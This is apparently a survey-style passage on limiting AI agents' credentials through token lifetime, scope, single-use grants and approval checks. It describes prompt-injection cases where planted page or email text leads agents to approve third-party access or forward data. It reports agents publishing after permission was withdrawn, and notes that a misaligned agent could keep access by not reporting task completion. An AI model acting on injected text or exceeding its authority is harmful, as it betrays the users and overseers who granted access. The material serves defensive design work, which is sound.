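Taipale and Lainio's worked example shows how delegation can increase the expected loss when a credential is compromised. In each of two pairs, one service issues credentials to the other, so whoever compromises the issuer gets both. One issuer has a 2% chance of compromise and the other has a 1% chance, so the expected number of services lost is 0.02 × 2 + 0.01 × 2 = 0.06. If a central issuer supplies all the services directly, the number falls to 0.03. Under the hazard model, halving the exposure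 window would achieve almost the same reduction, because it roughly halves each probability. An organization that cannot rearrange its services can therefore get a similar benefit, at least against theft, by replacing credentials twice as often.

### When renewal is a real check

Each expiry also lets the issuer refuse a new token. In most automatic renewal, issuers rarely do so because a hijacked agent's request looks like any other, as the previous section argued. An issuer can do better if it checks something the agent does not control.

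NIST's guidance on login sessions for people requires services to enforce a time limit even when the user's browser can prove that it holds the session's secret. When the session ends, a person outside the software has to log in again, whereas an agent's automatic renewal usually involves no one.

Artis proposes to end an agent's authority when its work ends. If the issuer relies on the agent to report that it has finished, a misaligned agent can keep its authority by not reporting it. The issuer could instead check with the system that assigned the task whether the task is still open. It could also check whether the user still has access to the files, whether the total time allowed for the task has run out, or whether a monitoring system has raised an alarm. None of these checks depends on what the agent reports, but the agent must not be able to change the information they use. An agent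 that can edit the task list, for example, could keep its own task open.

If the issuer renews a token only while the task is open, access lasts at most one token lifetime after the task closes, so a shorter lifetime helps even against a hijacked agent. Suppose the assistant receives a 15-minute token at 9:00 and the user closes the task at 9:05 by accepting its summary. The issuer refuses to renew the token, and access ends at 9:15. With a one-hour token, access would have continued until 10:00. While the task is open, however, the agent passes every renewal check, so it keeps its access for a few minutes if the task is a summary and for days if the task is to maintain a large software project.

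More frequent renewal helps only if each check can reveal something new. The earlier estimate of a hijacked agent's access assumed that every renewal had an independent chance of catching the agent. If that chance were one in ten, ten renewals would catch 65% of hijacked agents. But if the issuer checks the same unchanging facts each time, and those facts expose only one hijacked agent in ten, ten renewals catch just 10%, the same as a single renewal.

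RFC 9700 describes a check at renewal that detects stolen refresh tokens but not hijacked agents. Each time the client uses its refresh token, the issuer replaces it and cancels the old one. If a thief has copied the token, either the thief or the real client will eventually present a canceled one. The issuer cannot tell which of them presented it, but the reuse shows that two parties hold the token, so the issuer can cut off both. A hijacked agent never triggers this check because only one party is using the token.

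Issuers could also ask the user to approve each renewal. The user is outside the agent's control but may tire of the requests. NIST compares the problem to attacks in which criminals send someone login prompts until the person approves one. If the agent writes the explanation that the user reads before approving, the user is also partly relying on the agent's own account. Approval is more useful at a few important points in a task than every 15 minutes.

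### What very short lifetimes cost

AARC's *Recommendations for token lifetimes*, guidance from a European project on access to shared research computing, notes that users, operators and security experts disagree about the best lifetime. Shorter lifetimes put more load on the issuer, which operators have to run. Ten thousand agents working continuously need about three renewals a second with one-hour tokens, 11 with 15-minute tokens and 167 with one-minute tokens. RFC 6819 warns that short lifetimes also require the issuer's and the service's clocks to agree more closely. A service whose clock runs a minute fast will reject a one-minute token as soon as it arrives.

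Outages are a bigger concern. If the issuer fails for ten minutes and agents renew only at expiry, about a sixth of agents with one-hour tokens lose access before it recovers, as do all agents with five-minute tokens. If software instead renews tokens halfway through each lifetime, agents with one-hour tokens always have at least 30 minutes left and keep access throughout the outage, but agents with five-minute tokens still lose it within five minutes.

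## The case for narrow scope as the main protection

A bank that refuses payments above $500 refuses them in the first second of a token's life as well as in the last. This is the main reason to rely on scope more than on lifetime: a narrow scope limits the worst an agent can do, however fast it acts. Let *A* be the set of calls that a credential permits and *h*(*c*) the harm that a call *c* would do. The harm from the worst single call is then:

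max *h*(*c*), over all *c* in *A*

Neither the token's lifetime nor the agent's motive appears in this expression, and removing calls from *A* can lower the maximum but never raise it. Noyan argues in *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* that an agent cannot misuse a credential it does not have, however well it reasons or evades detection. The argument therefore applies to both hijacked and misaligned agents, as long as they cannot find a broader credential elsewhere.

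### From a whole account to a single payment

*Beyond OAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to pay a quarter of a Citi credit card balance from a Chase bank account if the card balance is over $1,000. The card balance is $1,200, so the correct payment is $300. Assume the user has $20,000 in checking and $50,000 in savings at Chase. The table shows how much a hijacked agent could cost the user at each level of scope.

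| Level | What the agent may do at Chase | Worst outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Whole account | Anything the user can do after logging in | $70,000 stolen, and perhaps loans in the user's name |
| One service | Anything in the payments service | $70,000 stolen, and perhaps regular payments out of future income |
| One action | Make transfers | $70,000 stolen |
| One resource | Make transfers from checking | $20,000 stolen |
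| Limits on arguments | Transfer up to $500 at a time from checking to the Citi card | $20,000 moved to the user's own card |
| Exact operation | Pay $300 to the Citi card, once | The payment the user asked for |

Narrowing a credential's scope from the whole account to one action protects none of the $70,000. The scope must specify an account to reduce the amount at risk, and must specify the recipient to make theft impossible.

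A limit on the amount of each transfer does little by itself. If the agent could send up to $500 at a time to anyone, it could empty the checking account in 40 transfers, which would take about half a second at the 5,000 operations a minute that Okta assumes. The scope also needs a limit on the total or on the number of payments. The survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes Bounded Agents, a system that keeps a budget and a history for each session. The system can also reject forbidden combinations of actions, such as reading private data and then posting to a public site, which two narrow permissions might otherwise allow.

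Surapani and colleagues would also limit what a tool returns to the model. In this example the agent needs the card balance but not the list of purchases.

### What carries each limit

An API key usually gives access to a whole service, and NIST describes such keys as broad and unscoped. OAuth scopes can limit access to a single action, but only if the service divides its scopes that finely. *MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) counted 10 scopes for Gmail's 79 API operations and 84 for Slack's 247. Agent protocols add little precision. *Security Threat Modeling for Emerging AI-Agent Protocols* (Anbiaee, Rabbani and colleagues, 2026) finds that MCP lacks fine-grained permissions and that tokens in Agent2Agent, Google's protocol for communication between agents, typically allow more than a task needs.

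*OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests* (Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell, 2023), also known as RFC 9396, is an OAuth extension that lets the client send a structured description of what it wants to do, which can include limits on resources and arguments. Its main example is a payment of €123.50 to "Merchant A", including the merchant's account number. The issuer uses these details to ask for the user's consent, then enforces that consent together with the bank. A sample token in the standard lasts an hour, but a hijacked agent can do little in that time if the bank makes the payment only once.

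In this format, a request that lists several actions and several kinds of data covers every combination of them, so a client that asks to read and write contacts and photos can change the contacts even if it only needed to read them. Services also define their own fields, so an issuer has no standard way to tell whether one request asks for more than another. *OAuth 2.0 RAR Metadata and Error Signaling* (Zehavi, 2026), a draft extension, adds that clients have to find out which details a service expects through separate agreements.

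With macaroons, the holder of a token can narrow it without going back to the issuer. Birgisson, Politz and colleagues (2014), in *Macaroons*, designed them as an improvement on web cookies, which Birgisson and colleagues describe as easy to steal and broad in authority. The issuer has a secret key *k* and computes a signature with HMAC, a function that nobody can run backwards:

*s*₀ = HMAC(*k*, identifier)

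To add a restriction such as "at most $500", the holder computes a new signature from the old one:

*s*₁ = HMAC(*s*₀, restriction)

The holder then passes on the identifier, the restriction and *s*₁, but keeps *s*₀. The bank knows *k*, so it can repeat both steps and check the result. Someone who received only *s*₁ can't remove the restriction, because that would require *s*₀.

If an agent narrows its own token before giving it to a second agent, the restriction binds only the second agent, because the first still has *s*₀. To limit the first agent, the issuer or the user's software must add the restriction before the agent gets the token. Madden (2024) notes that macaroons can carry ordinary OAuth limits, such as scope and expiry, but gives the lack of a standard as a reason not to use them.

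### Rules outside the token

Policy languages put the limits in software that checks the agent's calls. Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, describe a system whose rules cover both a tool's name and its arguments. Progent blocks any call that no rule allows. For the card payment, a rule might allow only transfers of up to $500 from checking to the Citi card.

A language model writes the first rules from the user's task, before the agent has read anything an attacker could have planted. The model proposes updates as the agent learns more, and a solver, a program that settles logical questions exactly, compares the new rules with the old ones. If the new rules allow nothing that the old ones blocked, they take effect at once. Any expansion needs approval from a person or through a setting chosen in advance. For example, once the agent has read the card balance, an update could change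 the limit from "up to $500" to "exactly $300". An attacker who manipulated this update might set the wrong amount, but could not raise the limit above $500 without approval.

Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a public test environment that measures whether agents finish their tasks and whether prompt injections succeed. They used GPT-4o, a 2024 model, both to run the agent and to write the rules. Progent reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 39.9% to 1.0%, and the agent completed its tasks about as often as it did without Progent. When the initial rules were not updated, the share of attacks that succeeded was 2.5%.

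The 1.0% figure comes from a setting that approved every expansion automatically. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that hostile text in a tool's output may lead Progent to loosen its rules. The solver can detect such a change, but automatic approval lets it through. When a person reviewed the initial rules and every expansion, no attack succeeded. Only 6% of updates were expansions, so few needed review.

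Progent protects only the calls that pass through it, and the version that runs as a separate proxy misses tools built into the agent. It also can't stop harm that needs only the task's own permissions, such as an attacker persuading a shopping agent to prefer one valid product over another.

### Why permission to transfer is too broad

Sharma and colleagues object that ordinary scopes cover an action but not its arguments. When the agent asks Chase to pay the card, Chase can only ask the user whether to grant permission for transfers, and the user must agree or give up on the task. Chase never learns that the correct amount is $300, that the money should go to Citi or that one payment is enough.

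More detailed scopes do not solve this problem. A bank with three accounts per customer, 50 possible recipients and ten ranges of amounts would need 1,500 scopes for transfers alone. None of them could express "a quarter of the balance", because nobody knows that amount until the agent checks the balance.

Rich Authorization Requests and macaroons can limit the payment to $300, but only once somebody has worked out that figure. The agent could read the balance, calculate the payment and ask the user to approve it. That is reasonable for one payment, but in a long task the user would have to check many intermediate results, and Sharma and colleagues expect people to turn on automatic approval instead.

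### How PAuth derives a permission from the task

Their alternative, PAuth, treats the task itself as the user's authorization. Each service works out which call the task should lead to and accepts only that call. The card payment would go as follows:

1. The user signs the text of the task, which prevents the agent from changing it. The agent's software sends the text to Citi and Chase, along with a list of the tools that both banks offer.
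2. At each bank, a language model translates the task into a short program in a restricted form of Python. The model has no access to web pages or other outside data, so an attacker cannot inject instructions there.
3. Ordinary software reduces the program to the part that determines the bank's own call, which the paper calls a slice. Chase's slice is a transfer to the Citi card of the Citi balance divided by four, on condition that the balance is over $1,000.
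4. The agent asks Citi for the balance. Citi returns $1,200 in an envelope, a signed record that links the number to the request that produced it.
5. The agent asks Chase to transfer $300 to the Citi card and attaches Citi's envelope.
6. Chase checks Citi's signature, confirms that $1,200 is over $1,000 and divides it by four. The amount and recipient match the slice, so Chase makes the payment.

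If an injection leads the agent to request $301, or to send the $300 to someone called John, the call does not match the slice, so Chase asks the user about that exact payment. The agent can't justify a larger payment by inventing a higher balance, because it can't forge Citi's signature.

Sharma and colleagues tested PAuth on 100 tasks, 95 of them based on AgentDojo, and on 634 adversarial calls that changed an amount or a recipient, used a tool the task did not need, or skipped a condition. PAuth accepted all 100 tasks and blocked all 634 calls by asking the user whether to proceed, so the protection still depends on users refusing payments they did not request.

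The wording of the tasks also affected the result. As originally worded, 29 of the 100 tasks led to a request for approval because they left out details or referred to other material. One task was to add a new colleague to the "necessary channels" on Slack, without specifying which ones. PAuth accepted all 100 only after the researchers filled in the missing details, though it blocked the adversarial calls with either wording.

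### What PAuth assumes

PAuth depends on the task being unambiguous, the user reading it carefully before signing and each service's model translating it correctly. Each service must also report its own data truthfully, such as Citi reporting the balance. The four models in the test correctly translated every task they received. Sharma and colleagues expect most translation errors to cause an unnecessary question instead of a wrong payment, because PAuth blocks any call that doesn't match a rule. That is less reassuring if the agent and the bank misread a task in the same way. If both take "balance" to mean the last statement when the user meant the current debt, the wrong payment will match the mistaken slice, so PAuth won't block it.

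Tasks that refer to other files are a more serious weakness. Suppose the user wants the agent to email the balance to the third address in a contacts file. PAuth can't predict that address, so it would ask for approval. To avoid this, the agent can look up the address, write it into the task and have the user sign the new text. An attacker who has altered the file could get a different address into that text, and the balance would leak unless the user noticed. Surapani and colleagues similarly warn that a manipulated prompt may request more than the user intended.

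Services would have to install PAuth's software or have a trusted proxy run it, and every service involved receives the text of the task. The translation cost between $0.002 and $0.038 per task in the test, and each service pays for it separately. PAuth's matching step checks the arguments and conditions of a call, but not whether the agent has already made it, so a bank such as Chase would need another safeguard, such as a single-use grant, against paying the same $300 twice.

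### Who writes the scope

Developers often choose an agent's permissions before they know its tasks. Surapani and colleagues think the flexibility that makes agents useful tempts developers to provide many tools and credentials from the start. In December 2025, Zhu and colleagues found that six of the connectors linking ChatGPT and Claude to other services requested more permissions than their tools needed. ChatGPT's Gmail connector requested scopes that covered 50 operations, when narrower ones covering 32 would have been enough. The connector could change and delete mail even though its interface offered only reading.

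A computer could instead choose the scope for each task. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* describes setting a token's scopes by semantic matching, which compares the meaning of the task with that of each scope. One system, CAPMAS, combines this with macaroons. But matching can only select from the scopes a service offers, so the best match for the card payment may still be permission to make any transfer.

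Language models also make mistakes when they choose scopes. Zhu and colleagues gave five models a finished plan and asked for the smallest set of scopes that would cover it. The three commercial models found it in 70–83% of cases and the two open ones in 20–34%. All five are now at least a year old, so current models may do better.

MiniScope, a system built by Zhu and colleagues, calculates which scopes an agent needs. It weights each scope by the number of operations it permits, then finds the set with the lowest total weight that covers the agent's plan. The user has to approve any scope the agent does not already have. The calculation is reliable, but the weight is a crude measure of danger, because a scope with one operation that sends money has a lower weight than a scope with ten that only read.

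There may not be a single narrowest choice of permissions. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) notes that Zhu and colleagues do not discuss whether their solution is unique. For example, an agent might be able to schedule a meeting by reading either the full details of one calendar or only the busy times in all of them. Neither permission contains the other, so someone has to judge which exposes less.

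The protection also depends on when the scope is set. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) describes CapScope, a system for coding agents that predicts the permissions a task needs before the agent sees any project files or tool output. Text in those files then can't influence the permissions, and any agents that help with the task must work within them. But for some tasks, the permissions needed become clear only along the way. In an example from Shi and colleagues, a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. The list requires the agent to read other emails and post a summary to Slack, which nobody could have predicted from the request. Another email contains an injected instruction to forward the inbox to an attacker. Since both the legitimate need for more access and the malicious one come from emails, a system that always refuses expansions fails the task, while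 always granting them may help the attacker.

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) proposes converting the user's instructions into structured permissions that a person can review. This is safer than relying on the prompt alone if the reviewer has time to read the permissions and can understand them.

### What a scope that is too tight costs

A scope that leaves out one necessary permission can stop an entire task. If each permission a task needs has an independent 99% chance of being in the scope, a task that needs five permissions has a 95% chance of finishing without interruption, and one that needs 20 has an 82% chance. An agent that can't continue may give up, ask the user or look for other access, such as a leftover credential.

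Narrow scopes also mean more approval prompts, which users tire of. Zhu and colleagues simulated three months of Gmail use and found that MiniScope needed confirmation for 18% to 60% of requests, depending on the kind of user. A simulated user who always chose "always allow" saw only a few prompts at the start, because the agent soon had every permission it could ask for. MiniScope's scopes are deliberately fairly coarse, and one simulated user had to confirm only a quarter as many requests as under a system that asked about each operation separately. The drawback is that MiniScope cannot stop an agent from using a different operation, or different arguments, within an approved scope.

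Choosing permissions more carefully can narrow an agent's scope without stopping its work. *From Procedures to Permissions* (2026) trained a model to set permissions for the agents it assigns to parts of a task. In one case, the model had to decide whether a reported change to a land boundary was justified. It assigned the satellite images, the survey data and the legal description to separate agents, gave each agent only the tools and folders it needed, and still completed the task. This is a single case study, but Progent's results on AgentDojo also suggest that tight limits need not make an agent much less useful.

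Surapani and colleagues note that researchers have no agreed way to evaluate such systems. They want tests to measure wrongly refused calls and the burden on users, as well as attacks prevented. By that standard, PAuth's requests for approval on legitimate tasks would count against it.

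## Authorizing every call separately

The narrowest credential covers a single call, such as one payment of a fixed amount to a named account. Some researchers want to authorize each call separately instead of giving agents tokens that last for a session. Yu, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *SUDP*, object to "authorization by exposure", where an agent can act only because its software holds a reusable secret. In their example, a coding agent holds a GitHub token, reads an injected instruction in a project's README file and pushes code to a public repository. They propose delegating one operation at a time and keeping the secret outside the agent's software, so that a hijacked agent could request the push but not carry it out alone.

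*The Agent Action Decision Protocol (AADP)* (Saha, 2026), an individual proposal to the IETF, would have the issuer decide whether a specific action, with specific argument values, may happen now. The decision can depend on how much the agent has already spent, whether an approval is still in force and whether somebody has used a kill switch. An ordinary token can't take account of this because the issuer creates it before the agent has chosen what to do.

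### How a single-use grant works

Suppose a user asks an agent to pay a supplier's $500 invoice. SUDP adds a custodian, a program outside the agent that stores the bank credential in encrypted form. The payment would go as follows:

1. The agent proposes a call with its arguments, in this case a transfer of $500 from checking to the supplier's account.
2. The software puts the request into a standard form, *o*, and the custodian supplies a random value, *r*, that it has never used before.
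3. The user reviews *o* on a device that the agent does not control. If the user agrees, the device signs a grant for that request and that random value.
4. The custodian checks the signature, confirms that the grant matches the proposed call and crosses off *r*.
5. The custodian decrypts the bank credential with a key that came with the grant, makes the transfer and returns only the result to the agent.

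The core of the grant is:

grant = Sign(H(*o*), *r*)

H is a hash function, which turns a request of any length into a short fingerprint. If the agent changes the amount to $501 or substitutes another account, the fingerprint changes and the custodian refuses the call. The custodian also refuses a second call with the same grant, because it has crossed off *r*. An intruder who reads the custodian's memory during the payment can still copy the bank credential, unless the custodian runs in protected hardware.

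The user's device is the issuer here, but Yu and colleagues also allow another agent with its own authority to be the issuer. *Agenra* (2026) presents a language for agent permissions and describes a similar single-use permit. The enforcing software matches the permit to the exact operation and arguments and uses it up before the tool runs.

Standards for such tokens are still in draft. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) sets out an approach that an IETF working group has adopted. According to a summary by API Evangelist, a site about API standards, the approach uses transaction tokens to narrow a long-lasting grant to a single call. A local "approve this tool call?" prompt does not count as authorization under this approach, so the agent's software has to turn the user's answer into an OAuth authorization before it contacts the service.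 A separate IETF draft ties each transaction token to a tool, a fingerprint of the parameters and a target resource.

### Why a new token for every call is not enough

A single-use grant shortens the lifetime and narrows the scope at once. It permits one call, and it stops working when the agent makes that call, however much time remains before expiry. An attacker who hijacks the agent in the middle of a task therefore inherits no authority except grants that the agent has not yet used. The harm from the worst single call becomes:

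max *h*(*c*), over all calls *c* that the issuer would approve

The protection now depends on what the issuer allows. If an issuer creates a new token for every call but gives each one the old scope `files:read` and never refuses a request, a hijacked assistant can still get a token and open the salary list, just as it could with an hour-long token. The shorter lifetime only helps against someone who copies a token and tries to use it after it expires. DataRobot's *Credentials should never reach the model*, a post by a company that sells agent software, uses the phrase "Smaller window, same failure" to describe agents that fetch their own tokens at runtime.

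Tying the token to the exact call does not help if the issuer still approves everything, and a careful issuer does not help if its tokens remain broad:

| | Issuer approves every request | Issuer checks each request |
|---|---|---|
| **Token covers all reading** | The agent asks for a token and opens the salary list | The agent asks to read the report, then uses the token to open the salary list |
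| **Token covers one exact call** | The agent asks for a token to open the salary list and gets it | The issuer refuses the request for the salary list |

Checking each call separately can also miss harm that builds up over many small payments, so Saha's protocol accounts for cumulative budgets.

### One approval, two payments

Suppose the $500 payment goes through, but the bank's confirmation gets lost. The agent can't tell whether the bank paid, so it requests the payment again. An issuer that only tracks used tokens will reject the old token but create a new one for the same payment. The supplier then receives $1,000 on a single user approval, even though each token was used only once. *Beyond Single-Use Tokens* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) calls this semantic replay.

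The failure can happen without an attacker. Xu and colleagues ran agents from three model families through 282 high-risk actions, with four kinds of uncertain outcome and three repetitions of each, or 10,152 runs in total. The agents requested an equivalent action again in 4,036 runs (39.8%). The rate was 58% after a lost confirmation, 46% after a timeout, 31% after an ambiguous result and 24% after a restart or a handover to another agent. Retrying after a timeout is often sensible, so making models never retry would be a poor remedy.

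Checking each request more carefully does not help either, because the second request is just as legitimate as the first. Progent, which checks tools and arguments against rules, allowed every repeated request in the tests. SUDP rejected a reused grant but allowed a new grant based on the same approval. Yu and colleagues' design requires the user to sign each grant separately, so in practice the user would probably see a second request, but might approve it out of habit. PAuth, which derives the permitted call from the user's task, has a similar gap.

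CapLease, the remedy that Xu and colleagues propose, keeps a lasting record of the approval itself. The record combines three things:

- the action, including the user, the operation, all its arguments and the target
- the particular occasion on which the user confirmed it
- the number of times the agent may carry it out, normally once

The record is designed to identify an action without using the token, the session or the agent that makes the request. If the agent crashes, restarts or passes the job to a second agent, a new request for the same payment therefore matches the existing record. A user who wants to pay $500 twice can confirm a second payment or approve two from the start.

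Each permitted use then goes through three states: issued, prepared and committed. Before contacting the bank, the software marks the payment as prepared in a single step that only one agent can complete, so two agents can't both proceed. It also sends the bank a key. If the confirmation is lost, the software retries with the same key, and the bank recognizes it and returns the first result instead of paying again. Once the bank confirms the payment, the record becomes committed.

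CapLease prevented every duplicate in tests on the 282 actions, and in 12,000 more tests that killed and restarted the software at different points. A conventional server-side database with the same records did equally well, so the protection comes from recording the approval and does not require a new kind of token. The steps took 0.92 milliseconds on average.

The guarantee against double payment also requires a bank that recognizes repeated keys. Without one, CapLease can still limit how many payments it starts, but it can't determine whether a payment went through if its confirmation was lost. The software must also recognize equivalent requests that are written differently, such as "$500" and "500.00 USD". Xu and colleagues tested this on 324 pairs of equivalent calls and 324 pairs with different effects. Rules written for each tool reduced the share of equivalent pairs that were missed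 from 13.9% to 0.9%, without treating any pair with different effects as equivalent.

### Approvals that no longer fit the action

A user might approve the $500 payment at 9:00, discover at 9:01 that the invoice is wrong and withdraw the approval. If the agent's software checked the approval at 9:00 and sends the payment at 9:02, the bank may still pay. Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use failure. A related failure can occur without any delay, when the agent does something the approval never covered.

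*Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) found both in 17 published security advisories for the coding tools Cursor and Claude Code and the agent OpenClaw. In 12 of them, the action went beyond the approval even though nothing had changed since the approval. One product showed the user a command without some of its arguments. Others ran an approved command in a different directory, on a different machine or with different environment settings. A fingerprint of the command's text would not have caught all of these, so a grant has to cover everything that determines the command's effect.

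In the other five, something the approval depended on changed after the user gave it. For example, a user approved `sh ./script.sh`, and someone rewrote the script before it ran, leaving the command itself identical. The vendors have fixed all 17 problems, and 13 of the 17 concerned OpenClaw, so the collection documents how approvals fail but does not estimate how often.

Santos-Grueiro proposes commit-time authorization, in which the service checks the approval at the moment it makes a change permanent. At that moment, one complete justification must meet five conditions:

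- the approval is still in force
- the facts behind it, such as the version of a file, are still current
- any earlier steps it depends on have finished
- it names the exact change that the service is about to make
- nobody has canceled the part of the task that led to the change

All five must belong to the same approval, because a service that checks them separately can allow a call it should reject. Suppose somebody approves a change to version 7 of a support ticket. The ticket then moves to version 8, and somebody approves the change again but later withdraws that second approval. The first approval is still in force and the second is for the current version, so separate checks could pass even though no valid approval covers the change to version 8.

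The service must also perform the check and the change as one indivisible step, or the approval could lapse between them. This is harder when one service records approvals and another makes the changes. In that case, the approval service issues a single-use, short-lived reservation for the exact change, and the other service uses up the reservation as it makes the change.

A reservation remains usable after the user withdraws the approval, so its expiry matters. A reservation that lasts ten seconds leaves a gap of about ten seconds, apart from small differences between the services' clocks. But its lifetime can be much shorter than an ordinary token's. With 16 programs writing to separate targets on cloud machines, at least 99.69% of requests finished within a 300-millisecond limit. This is one of the few places where a lifetime shorter than a second is practical, because the agent has no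 work to do between when the reservation is issued and when it is used.

Santos-Grueiro tested the approach on agents that fixed software bugs and then published the result. In 12 runs with GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, the release service withdrew permission to publish to production after the agent had read that permission. The service accepted all 12 publications when it checked only that the target had not changed, and none when it also checked the permission. With both checks, it still accepted all 12 publications from runs where the permission remained in force. After the refusal, the agents published to a separately approved test environment in 11 runs, as their instructions allowed, and stopped in the other.

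None of these agents checked whether the permission was still in force before first trying to publish. This is more informative than the blocking itself, which is expected of any service that enforces the rule. All the code passed its tests, so an evaluation of the finished work alone would have counted the unauthorized publications as successes. In a separate test, these three models each took at most one unauthorized action when they were promptly told about a change. But an approval can also lapse after the agent last looks, so notices can't replace the service's check.

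Santos-Grueiro's software took 0.17 to 0.63 milliseconds longer to check a request than a simpler authorizer with the same evidence and rules. On average, it added less than one millisecond to a complete process that took 47 to 57 milliseconds. The main drawback is likely to be unnecessary refusals when the rules are too strict. In one test, an approval covered a specific version of a whole ticket, so a change to a field the agent had not read invalidated the approval.

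### Why people approve dangerous calls

Single-use grants are only as good as the decisions to approve them, and even a careful person can't make hundreds of careful decisions a day. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the permission prompts in its coding agent. Most prompts concern harmless commands, so this rate doesn't prove carelessness. An experiment with 1,053 paid testers provides better evidence. It replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command, and only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

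Anthropic published these figures to justify replacing most prompts with an automated check, and the testers had less to lose than ordinary users because they were not working on their own projects. But other research supports the same conclusion. Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping the review under time pressure. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105. In 80 of those, actions went ahead without a prompt, often because the user had turned prompts off to avoid answering hundreds per session. In 31, the prompt did not make clear what the command would do. For example, `python3 setup.py` looks routine but runs whatever code the file contains.

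Users might pay more attention if they saw fewer prompts. Anthropic's users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Many users who reject a plan may just want a different design, so the figure does not show that they notice dangers. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes approving a whole plan as one way to reduce fatigue, along with "always allow" settings, which silently widen what the agent may do. A plan can also widen what the agent may do if it leaves out details the agent will only learn later, such as the account number on an invoice.

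An agent that writes the approval prompt can also mislead an attentive user. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) sets two conditions for a sound approval. Someone who controls the agent must not be able to produce the approval, and the approval must be tied to the exact action that follows. The second condition comes from European payment rules, which tie a customer's confirmation code to the amount and the recipient.

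Kodathala and colleagues tested how the wording of an approval prompt affected 15 language models acting as approvers. The models caught 30% of attacks when they read the agent's description of its action, and 98% when they read a card that separate software had built from the action itself. With the card, they also refused 16% of harmless requests, mostly because the test materials contained placeholder text that looked suspicious. The results show how much an agent's description can leave out, but the study had no human participants, so it doesn't show whether people would read the card.

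A hijacked agent can also repeat a refused request until the user approves it. If a user refuses a dangerous request 90% of the time and each decision is independent, the agent has a 41% chance of getting at least one approval in five requests. Locking the agent out after three refusals lowers that chance to 27%. Kodathala and colleagues' system had such a lockout and also limited how often an agent could ask, but repeated requests still succeeded 45% to 60% of the time against a simulated human approver.

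### Automated approvers

In Anthropic's experiment, an automated approver that replaces most approval prompts blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that the testers saw, and its success rate did not decline over a session. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that this approver is a language model that receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed calls. It does not receive the agent's explanations, so the agent can't use them to justify a call. It also does not receive web pages, files or other tool results, where an attacker could plant instructions.

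The earlier version that Anthropic describes there missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone too far while trying to help. In most of the missed cases that Anthropic examined, the approver detected the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. A user who asks an agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. A fingerprint of the exact call can't prevent this mistake, because it doesn't show what the user meant.

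The same version blocked 0.4% of harmless calls. If these errors are independent, an agent that makes 200 harmless calls has a 55% chance of at least one wrong refusal. The agent can usually try another approach, so a refusal does little harm unless the task depends on that particular call.

There is less evidence about how well the approver stops hijacked agents. In an evaluation that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, no prompt injection succeeded against three Claude models with the check turned on. But only 0.09% of injections succeeded against Anthropic's latest models with permission checks turned off, so the approver had very little to prevent.

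### When the agent gives the approval

Under OAuth, the user normally approves a request for access in a browser. An agent that operates the browser can give that approval itself. *The Agent Clicks Approve* (Hossen, 2026) tested this with agents working in a user's signed-in session. In one scenario, the user asked only for a summary of a page. A two-sentence note on the page described an access review as a required first step, and the agent followed a link and approved another company's access to the account. In a second scenario, the user asked the agent to complete any pending setup tasks, and a note on the page led it to register an outside address to receive the account's billing events.

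The agents completed the unauthorized action in all 73 runs that had no defense. They ran on Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5, both older than the current leading models, and success varied with the model and the wording of the note. Even so, the result undermines the assumption that a click on a consent page comes from the user, and short-lived, narrowly scoped tokens give no protection if the agent can approve the next one itself.

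Hossen then told Claude Haiku 4.5 explicitly that page text was untrusted and that only the user's task could authorize access. The agent still completed the action in 7 of 10 runs. A check at the service worked much better. Before the agent started, the service received a list of what the task authorized, such as access for a named application to a named account. The agents sent unauthorized requests in all 70 runs with this check, and the service rejected every one. It also allowed the action in all 73 runs where the user had asked for it.

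A list that names only the application would not stop an agent from approving access to the wrong account. In one test, the user authorized access to an account called Billing Workspace Archive, but the page requested access to Billing Workspace. Claude Haiku 4.5 tried to approve the request in all five of its runs, while GPT-5.5 did not try in any of its eight.

The check works only if the service knows that an agent is using the session and receives the list through a channel that web pages can't influence. In the experiment, the software that produced the list from the user's task recognized only two ways of phrasing an authorization. A vague request such as "complete any pending setup tasks" authorizes nothing, so the user has to restate it with the exact address, even if the one on the page is legitimate.

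An attack can also reach the user through the agent. In 49 of the 53 runs in which the service blocked an access request, the agent's final answer listed approving the access as a next step. If the user follows that advice, the approval is genuine, so the service has no basis for rejecting it. Hossen therefore recommends that the service report its decision directly to the user.

### What the agent must not be able to forge

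To judge a call, an issuer needs several facts that must come from somewhere other than the agent:

| What the issuer must know | Where it can come from | What can happen if the agent supplies it |
|---|---|---|
| What the user asked for | The user's own messages or a signed task | Injected text becomes part of the request |
| What the call will do | The exact request and a verified description of the tool | A deletion passes for a read |
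| Where the arguments came from | Records kept by the software that runs the tools | An attacker's account number passes for the user's choice |
| Whether the agent has used the approval | A lasting record at the issuer or the service | The bank pays twice |
| Whether the approval still holds | The approval service, when the change takes effect | A withdrawn approval still works |

Digital signatures protect these facts from later changes but do not ensure that they were correct when signed. Xu and colleagues tested 9,584 security cases and found no unsafe actions when all the trusted information was correct. Mislabeling tools that make changes as read-only led to unsafe actions in 97% of cases, treating outside content as if it came from the user did so in 94%, and leaving out the organization's own rules did so in only 1.5%.

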